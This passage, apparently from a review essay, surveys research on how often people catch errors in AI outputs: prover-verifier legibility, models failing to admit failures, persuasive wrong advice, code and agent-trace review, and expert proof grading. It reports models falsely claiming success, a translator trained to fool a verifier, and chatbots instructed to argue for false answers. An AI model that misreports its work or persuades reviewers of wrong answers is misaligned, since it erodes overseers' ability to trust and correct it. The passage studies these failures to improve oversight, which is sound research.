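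The same pilot included a version of the game that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right, much as ordinary RLHF does. Contractors were no better at judging this prover's solutions in later rounds, but the pilot's flaws apply to this result too.

### The legibility tax

OpenAI reports that checkability training raised accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax", and it gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason not to use the method. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it can't be applied directly where nobody knows which outputs are right.

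Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a "solver" only to get the right answer, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions, without changing the answer, so that a small verifier could check them. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. A single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3% right.

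This removes the loss of accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to judge. The other 43% of answers are also a concern, because the translator has to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In their proof, Kim and Lee describe the translator's role in those cases as tricking the verifier. The reward in their experiment deducted points for a convincing translation of a wrong answer, but deducted more for an unconvincing one. Unless the verifier is very good, this could make wrong answers easier to believe.

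### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Models can also become harder to supervise because they attempt more questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) documented this in 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, drawn from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BigScience's BLOOM. The researchers gave the models five kinds of task, each with 15 wordings of the request, and used software to sort about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and "avoidant".

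An avoidant answer could be a refusal, an excuse, or text that didn't answer the question, which was common in the early models. Later models gave more correct answers and far fewer avoidant ones, with almost none from GPT-4. But they also gave wrong answers that looked plausible to many of the questions that earlier models would have avoided.

A model that gives wrong answers instead of avoiding questions makes a reader's job harder, because readers can easily see that a question was avoided but have to check an answer to find out that it is wrong. Suppose an older model gets 50 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 10 wrong, while a newer one gets 65 right, avoids 5 and gets 30 wrong. If readers accept 30% of each model's wrong answers, they will accept 3 from the older model and 9 from the newer one. Readers accept three times as many errors from the newer model even though it is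 more accurate and its errors are no more persuasive.

Training on human approval may have contributed, since developers have often penalized answers that hedge. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in the BLOOM family, whose developers fine-tuned the later versions on a mixture of tasks without human feedback. The share of wrong answers also rose considerably with scale among models with no such fine-tuning.

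Zhou and colleagues then looked for a level of difficulty at which people could safely rely on the models. They measured a question's difficulty by how likely people thought the average person was to get it wrong. A level could be safe because the questions were so easy that the model never failed, or so hard that it always declined to answer. They found almost no such levels. The main exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard ones. As questions got harder, the rate at which models declined to answer rarely rose as fast as their error rate.

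A level might still be safe if people caught the errors. To test whether they did, the researchers asked participants recruited online, mostly non-experts, to mark answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure.

| Task | What the model had to do | Where errors were rare and people usually caught them |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add numbers of up to 100 digits | Easy sums |
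| Anagrams | Unscramble words of 3 to 20 letters | A wider range of difficulty |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another | Nowhere |
| Science | Answer basic to graduate-level multiple-choice questions | Nowhere |
| Transforming information | Reformat, edit or extract information from a text | Nowhere |

The two tasks with a safe range are also the simplest to check. A reader can check an anagram by comparing the letters, but checking the geography answer requires populations and distances for several cities. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to the hard ones.

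The paper's main text plots these errors by difficulty but gives no overall rate. Futurism, a technology news site, reported that participants misjudged answers 10% to 40% of the time, but didn't separate misses from false alarms. The published breakdown is by difficulty, not by model, so it doesn't show whether people missed a larger share of the newer models' errors.

These results describe models several years old. The researchers left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, both of which are now standard. Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of the study with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work may be *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), in which 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition-level math problems with and without a written justification. Its purpose was to find out which AI raters judge most like people, so it can't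 show how human error has changed between model generations.

### Whether a model admits that it failed

A model that fails at a problem can help the reader by admitting it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep doing this after training that rewards only success. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They started with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that they had already taught to report its failures, and trained it 20 separate times, changing only the random choices made during training.

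The 20 resulting models were similarly good at the task, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems. But the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. If two models each failed 60 out of 100 problems, the one with the highest admission rate would leave about 6 failures unadmitted, and the one with the lowest would leave about 44. When a model didn't admit a failure, it either ended without comment or claimed to have succeeded. False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

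Training didn't consistently make the models less candid. The trained models admitted 63% of their failures on average, compared with 68% for the starting model, and half of the runs ended above the starting rate. But the outcome was unpredictable. In one test, the researchers saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the randomness in its later attempts. The final models admitted anywhere from 11% to 88% of their failures, the widest spread among eight such tests.

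Feng and colleagues attribute the instability to the lack of any reward for reporting, which lets the behavior drift. They found the same instability with a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question". When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should say it, its frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt showed when to say it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after training.

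Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed attempts reduced the instability. The penalty roughly halved the spread in admissions on Countdown, but the small model solved fewer problems. In a larger 7-billion-parameter version, it reduced false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14%, and silent failures from 21% to 2%.

No human reviewers took part, and a person could check a Countdown answer in seconds. Admissions would matter more for work that takes hours to check, where a reviewer may have little other evidence. Smaller tests on Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi models also showed a smaller spread. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of failures after a model is retrained, even if its test scores haven't changed.

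### Separating the model from the questions and the readers

A trend across model versions can reflect changes in the questions and the reviewers as well as the models. A better model gets more of the easy questions right, so its remaining errors tend to be on harder ones, which reviewers might miss more often whichever model wrote the answer. Reviewers may also gain experience, get tired or come to trust a system that is usually right. Wen and colleagues dealt with the difference in question difficulty by measuring misses on questions that both versions got wrong. Kirchner and colleagues left out problems that a model always or never solved, so their contractors may have judged each version on a somewhat different set.

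Experiments with AI checkers can control for this more easily. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models check one another's answers, and measured how often they caught errors on problems that every model had sometimes got wrong. On the same set of problems, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, missed 32% of the wrong math answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B. The difficulty of the problem had no consistent effect on how often checkers caught errors.

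The researchers' explanation resembles what Wen and colleagues saw in their reading task. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their answers easy for the checker to reject. Stronger models tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. A better checker didn't help much, since GPT-4o's advantage over a small model shrank as the models writing the answers got stronger. People might do better or worse than these checkers, but they would probably also have difficulty with a consistent argument built on an early mistake.

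More accurate models don't always produce reasoning that is harder to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the opening portions of stronger models' correct reasoning and measured how often the weak models could solve the problem from there. Across 12 openly available models, more accurate models tended to produce less usable reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usability, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first.

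## Experiments with confident and well-argued wrong answers

A newer model's wrong answers usually differ from an older model's in several ways, so comparing models can't show which difference misled people. Other researchers have started from answers they know to be wrong and varied whether people see the answer, how sure it sounds, how long the explanation is, or whether people can discuss it with the system that gave it.

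### A wrong answer in place of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model was almost always wrong.

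In Study 1a, people answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions without AI and to 6% with it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so for Study 1b the researchers stored wrong answers in advance and showed one to anyone who asked for advice. The share of "I don't know" answers in Study 1b fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it.

This matters for audits because reviewers who are unsure about an output can send it to someone else, and they lose that chance to catch an error when a fluent answer makes them feel sure.

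The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Participants in the paid groups earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 3, a reminder of this rule appeared with every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
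|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 (812 people) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3 (843 people) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4 (853 people) | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Pooled across the unpaid groups, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Only Study 2 measured confidence, which rose on a 100-point scale from 30 to 76 among unpaid participants and from 38 to 74 among paid participants.

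In Study 3's unpaid groups, the share of wrong answers (those that were neither correct nor "I don't know") rose from about 40% to 87%. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have said "I don't know", but some came from people who would have been right.

Payment helped a little. People with access to AI consulted it less often when they were paid (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, compared with 5.3) and got more answers right, but they still did worse than unpaid people without AI. The payment rule made answering worthwhile only for someone who was more than 50% sure. Under it, the paid group with AI in Study 3 lost an average of about six cents per question, compared with about half a cent for the paid group without AI.

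Participants had no way of knowing that Marcoccia and colleagues had picked questions to defeat the model. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading commercial models, those models were often right on all but the hardest, so someone used to them would have had some reason to trust the answer on the screen. The researchers therefore go too far when they argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly because the advice was nearly always wrong. The experiments show how people treat an AI answer they can't easily check, but not whether people would keep trusting a system that had already misled them.

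### After a run of bad advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again.

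The advisor in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to say false things. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

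Earlier bad advice made people warier only if they found out it was bad. In Experiment 1, the 123 participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% switched to the advisor's answer if the advisor had always been right, and 61% did if it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, another 128 people had the same conversations but never saw the correct answers, and the rates were 90% and 89%, respectively.

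Those figures are high partly because the participant had been very unsure about the fifth question. Experiment 3, with 420 people, was a harder test because the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the advisor always had to argue for a wrong answer.

| Experiment 3, conversations only | Switched after four rounds of good advice | Switched after four rounds of bad advice |
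|---|---|---|
| Saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not see them | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance.

People did notice some of the bad advice. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, among people who never saw the correct answers, the advisor persuaded 81% of those who initially disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But receiving four wrong arguments did not make people more suspicious of the fifth. Participants in Experiment 2 rated the always-wrong advisor as making more mistakes than the always-right one, yet they followed both equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer without being confident enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

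In Experiment 1, even people who knew the advisor had been wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations. An auditor looking for deception would need to tell the two apart.

### A conversation compared with a bare hint

Experiment 3 also tested how much the conversation mattered. About half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a single line claiming that a particular answer was correct. In the final round, where that answer was always wrong, 17% of them switched to it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The researchers estimated that about 3% would have switched by chance, so the line alone had some effect even on people who were confident and right.

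The 25-percentage-point gap may overstate the effect of argument. The instructions attributed the hint to "an experimental AI assistant", while people in the conversation groups were told only that they would talk to "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made some people less willing to follow the hint. A conversation also combines reasons, extra length, a friendly manner and replies to objections, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

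The quality of the argument seems to matter too. In Experiment 4, 263 adults discussed their questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and each advisor was told to argue for an assigned answer. When that answer was false, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people in the final round, while human advisors persuaded 33%. The human advisors often knew little about the subject and sometimes invented facts that were easy to doubt, such as Mount Everest being less than a mile tall.

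### Explanations for false verdicts

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested explanations more cleanly in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), later published as *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). In the 2024 version, 1,192 people each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). They then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Half the participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and the other half also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

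A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the explanation increased the verdict's effect by a little over 40%.

People also changed their ratings more after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned toward the right answer, so an honest explanation had less room to change their ratings.

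For false headlines, explanations that didn't logically support their verdict were 0.35 points less persuasive, even if what they said was true. That is about as much as having an explanation had added. People can apparently notice when a reason doesn't fit its conclusion, even if they can't tell whether the reason is true.

The trivia results need more caution because at least one reference label looks wrong. The 2024 version lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and its example of a deceptive explanation says the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are bright orange, so a participant who accepted that explanation would have been right.

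### Length

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and between 50% and 63% of them were correct. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people saw one of three versions of each answer. The long version had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short version had 24 to 34. The third, about nine words long, stated only the model's confidence, without reasons.

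Participants were more confident in short explanations than in bare statements, and more confident still in long ones. But the added text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If we randomly pick one right and one wrong answer, the chance that participants rated the right one higher was about 57% with bare statements and 54% with long explanations. Guessing would give 50%.

Length therefore raised confidence in right and wrong answers alike. A reviewer who reacted this way would raise fewer false alarms but miss more wrong answers.

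### Assertive tone

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the answers sounded. For all three models, people were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in "I am somewhat sure" and most confident in "I am sure".

Responding to tone is reasonable if the tone is informative. The researchers measured each model's internal confidence using the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. In the same kind of comparison between a right and a wrong answer, internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. For people reading the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59% or 60%, so those explanations left out useful information. When the researchers looked only at cases where the stated certainty matched the internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

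An earlier study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), examined tone in a task much closer to an audit. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 AI-written texts, including news summaries and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. The researchers carefully labeled 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the real error rates.

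The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, and the shortfall was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' labels showed fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also varied how complicated the vocabulary was, but this had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

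These results compare error rates, so they show misses minus false alarms rather than a miss rate. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The models date from 2023 and were much weaker than today's, but the finding is about readers, and there is no obvious reason it would no longer hold.

### From people seeking answers to people looking for faults

Most of these participants were students or members of the public who wanted an answer, whereas an auditor's reviewers are given an answer and asked to find what is wrong with it. This difference matters most for Marcoccia and colleagues' results. Their participants needed something to write down, and the AI supplied it, but a reviewer can reject an answer without offering a better one. The fall in "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% may therefore be much smaller among reviewers, and the other 97% should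 not be read as a miss rate.

Reviewers can often look things up as well, but Steyvers and colleagues told people answering short trivia questions not to, and Jones and colleagues excluded participants who admitted doing so. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether their participants checked elsewhere. These experiments are therefore a better guide to outputs that reviewers can't practically verify than to outputs that come with a source. Reviewers can still miss errors when they have a source, though, as Wen and colleagues' reading task showed.

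The effect of tone is the result most likely to carry over to human review of AI outputs, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were doing a reviewer's job, marking whether each error type on a list was present. Another part of that study suggests why the checklist didn't protect them. The researchers sometimes showed a response that belonged to a different question. This made the response irrelevant but its facts no less true, and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. Crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these responses. They seem to have let an overall impression affect every item on the list, which would favor a response that made a good impression.

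*Plausibility as Failure* similarly reports that evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. But the researchers changed the scoring forms along with the tasks, so the denser tasks may not fully explain the increased reliance on surface features.

Overconfidence also appears when people check claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, with or without help such as retrieved passages or a model's explanation. People who had help were more than 60% confident on average, even when they were wrong, while those without help had little confidence in their judgments. Retrieved passages produced more of this confidence than model explanations alone did, so the problem isn't limited to model-written text.

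The finding about feedback probably also applies to people who review AI outputs. Auditors hire reviewers because nobody yet knows which outputs are bad, so reviewers, like the participants who never saw the correct answers, don't usually learn which of their verdicts were mistaken. Reading many misleading outputs from a model may therefore not make them warier of the next one.

Auditors also can't assume that knowledgeable reviewers won't be misled. People who rated themselves as more expert were no better at resisting persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments, and not significantly better at spotting wrong answers in Steyvers and colleagues' study. Both results rely on self-ratings by students or members of the public, so they are weak evidence about real specialists. In Jones and colleagues' data, people who enjoyed effortful thinking tended to be more resistant, but only slightly.

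The 42% switching rate after a conversation is harder to apply to reviewers. In those conversations, the advisor answered objections and sometimes complimented the participant. Jones and colleagues found that people were more likely to switch when the advisor flattered them in its first message, but the study can't show whether the flattery was the cause. A reviewer usually reads a transcript of someone else's conversation, so the compliments are aimed at another person and nobody answers the reviewer's doubts. The rate for reviewers could well be lower.

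General studies of persuasion resemble auditing even less. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Opinions and donations have no correct answer to check against, so the study doesn't measure how often people accept an error.

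Reviewers' initial confidence may matter more than any of these differences. When Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments, they found that the advisor was more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but only with people who were confident in their own answer. True arguments succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than false ones among people who were 90% confident, but only about one point more often among people who were 50% confident. If reviewers respond in the same way, a good argument for a wrong answer will be most dangerous when the work is too hard for them to form a confident view.

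## Experiments with work that is hard to check

Programmers can check an AI agent's code by reading, running and testing it, while people answering film trivia had no similar way to check the answers they saw. Programmers still approve a lot of faulty code, and people reviewing other complex work make similar mistakes. Reviewers may not have enough time, skill or evidence, and most experiments don't separate the effects of these three limits.

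### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people use a coding agent to write short Python functions. Each person had six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed a set of automatic checks, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, and they decided when to hand it in.

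Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded outcome. The researchers traced how far participants got in the other 43.

| Where the attempt stopped | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognize it | 5 |
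| Recognized the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

Participants did some extra checking of the code in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 40 tasks they checked something relevant to the requirements, in 35 they produced evidence that revealed the defect, and in 30 they recognized it. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 30 tasks, and fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

An auditor's reviewer only has to notice a defect, not repair it. If we count the two extra fixes as defects noticed, participants noticed 32 defects and missed 39, a miss rate of 55%.

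One of the tasks, about billing, shows why general checking so often failed. The function had to keep a running total of a member's approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its own work, would not necessarily expose this error. Even a participant who thought to test a cancelled charge would see nothing wrong. Testing an approved charge with an equal refund would expose it. With $40 of each, the total should be zero, but the faulty function would return $40. A general test misses the error because the code is right for most inputs, including the ones tested.

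Participants fixed the defect 75% of the time in the billing task, the easiest of the six, and 8% of the time in the hardest. The 55% miss rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, and an auditor shouldn't apply it to other code.

Participants' confidence ratings were almost no help in identifying failed tasks. In 34 of the 43 failed tasks, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed, and only one said the reverse. An auditor choosing which verdicts to recheck might therefore learn more by asking reviewers how carefully they looked than by asking how sure they are.

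Even short pieces of code can be hard to check. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are short statements of what must be true when a program runs. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment. Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit. An assertion may take seconds to read, but checking it requires thinking through every case it covers.

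### How long wariness lasts

After their first three tasks, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study learned how their solutions had fared. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They did extra checking about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted and they recognized the defect more often (54% of the time, up from 31%). One participant recalled suspecting "a trap in the questions" after failing a task that had seemed to go well. Everyone received the feedback, so practice may explain part of the gain. But the result fits Jones and colleagues' finding that bad advice makes people warier only if they learn it was bad.

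A visible failure might also make people more alert, at least briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a failed check, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success was enough to make people relax again.

But only six people had the second ordering, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The drop to 9% is also oddly large. Participants who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in a round fixed about 39% of silent defects, and the rate should have returned to about that level if wariness had merely worn off. Some of the difference probably comes from the particular people or tasks in the small group.

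If the effect is real, it matters more for audits than for this experiment. When one output in a hundred is bad, a reviewer will see nearly every bad output after a long run of acceptable ones.

### Records of what an agent did

An agent that works on the web is harder to review than one that writes a short function, because its answer may depend on dozens of pages that the reviewer never saw. Developers usually provide a trace, a record of the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well people find errors using traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser for its user.

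In the first study, participants supervised the agent with its existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two new items.

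Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. This time, people looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was right.

- A flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order.
- A "citation" display explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots.
- A "specification" display listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed along the way.

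Participants correctly identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with citations and 65% with the specification. Each display was used with a different set of tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Still, participants' reasons suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart can show that the agent had a sensible plan without showing whether it carried out each step properly.

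For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the reader to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

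| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

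Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants raised two fewer false alarms. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

The change in confidence may be the more serious problem. With the original display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so an auditor could have rechecked the hesitant approvals first. That difference disappeared with the redesigned display. The numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the rise in confidence on missed errors barely excludes zero. But there is no sign that the redesign helped people tell their correct approvals from their mistaken ones.

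Part of the explanation is that the researchers made the check marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green mark. The redesign helped people find the agent's evidence faster but added no independent evidence. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Web access may also have narrowed the gap between the displays, because many people redid the task themselves.

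Some faults leave no evidence in the trace. If the agent never opened the page with the right price, no screenshot will show that price. One participant said they could check whether particular facts were right, but said of the agent's search, "I can't really check that". Others wanted to know which sources the agent had passed over and what it had looked for and not found.

### A scientist supervising agents

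These experiments all used tasks that researchers had prepared. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes three sessions of real work at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. One scientist directed a team of Claude agents. A lead agent assigned work to four specialists, which ran the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure next and reported results. Afterwards, an AI model read the complete message logs and identified who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

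According to this count, the scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in the three sessions. The model counted an error only when someone later corrected it, so these figures don't measure the scientist's sensitivity or show that the scientist missed most errors. In the third session there were 57 such errors. The scientist was the first to catch 15, the lead agent caught 23, and the specialists caught the other 19. We don't know how many of those 42 the scientist would have caught if no agent had caught them first, and the total leaves out errors that nobody caught. The scientist's true sensitivity could therefore be higher or lower than 26%.

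The percentages also exclude the lead agent's own mistakes. The scientist caught 23%, 5% and 17% of those. The count depends on how the model interpreted the logs, but a human annotator checked 21 of the corrections and agreed with the model's full account of 18 of them.

The individual cases are more informative than the percentages. In one, the agents were supposed to be able to move the measuring position in steps as small as 0.01 mm. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct, but the scientist looked at a plot of the measured positions and saw that they still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, because the program wasn't applying the setting. Like the programmers who tested a cancelled charge, the lead agent had done a check that was accurate but couldn't have revealed the fault. The scientist caught the fault by looking at the result itself, and knew enough about the experiment to see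 that it was wrong.

### Expert graders of proofs

Specialists with clear standards can do much better. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues recruited 13 judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it. The judges marked 5,062 proofs by six AI models, using detailed guidelines and, where available, the official solution, and found 43% correct. They had little help from the models in finding the incorrect proofs, because only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that the researchers analyzed included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem.

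Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. The researchers used this to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives a *p* of about 5%. But the formula treats misses and false alarms as equally likely, and the researchers report that most disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. Suppose that all of them did. Only the incorrect proofs, about 57% of the total, could then produce a disagreement, and the miss rate *q* would satisfy

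0.096 = 0.57 × 2*q*(1 − *q*)

The solution is an error rate of about 9%, nearly twice the published rate. Even that may be too low, because judges don't err independently. If one judge misses a subtle error, the other is more likely than average to miss it too. When both miss it, they agree, so the proof counts as evidence that they are reliable.

Judges could also decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, which removed some of the hardest cases. For most of the project, they also saw an AI-written list of possible problems with each proof, so the agreement rate doesn't measure fully unaided review. Even so, Dekoninck and colleagues' judges appear to have missed far fewer faults than the programmers did.

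### When experts disagree

Much of the work that AI systems now do can't be marked right or wrong the way a proof can, so when two judges disagree, neither has necessarily made a mistake. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton wanted to build a test of whether AI models can judge research, which required labels that experts would agree on. They asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 research proposals that Claude had written. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

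Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair had the same preference only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Discussion alone didn't help, and agreement between the pairs was 49% afterwards. It reached 68% only for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion.

For the final test, the team also required that the researcher's scores for the two proposals differ by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimated that other experts would agree with the label 77% of the time. Because different people had often scored the two proposals in a pair, they made this estimate by drawing scores at random from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. On the 50 pairs where they could use another researcher who had scored both proposals,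 agreement was 83%. Both figures come from pairs chosen because the answer seemed clear, so experts would probably agree less often on an ordinary pair.

It would be a mistake to read the 77% as experts being wrong 23% of the time. The label is one researcher's preference, and when another expert disagrees with it, either of them may be mistaken. It is also possible that neither is. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons for disagreement that came up in the discussions:

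| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
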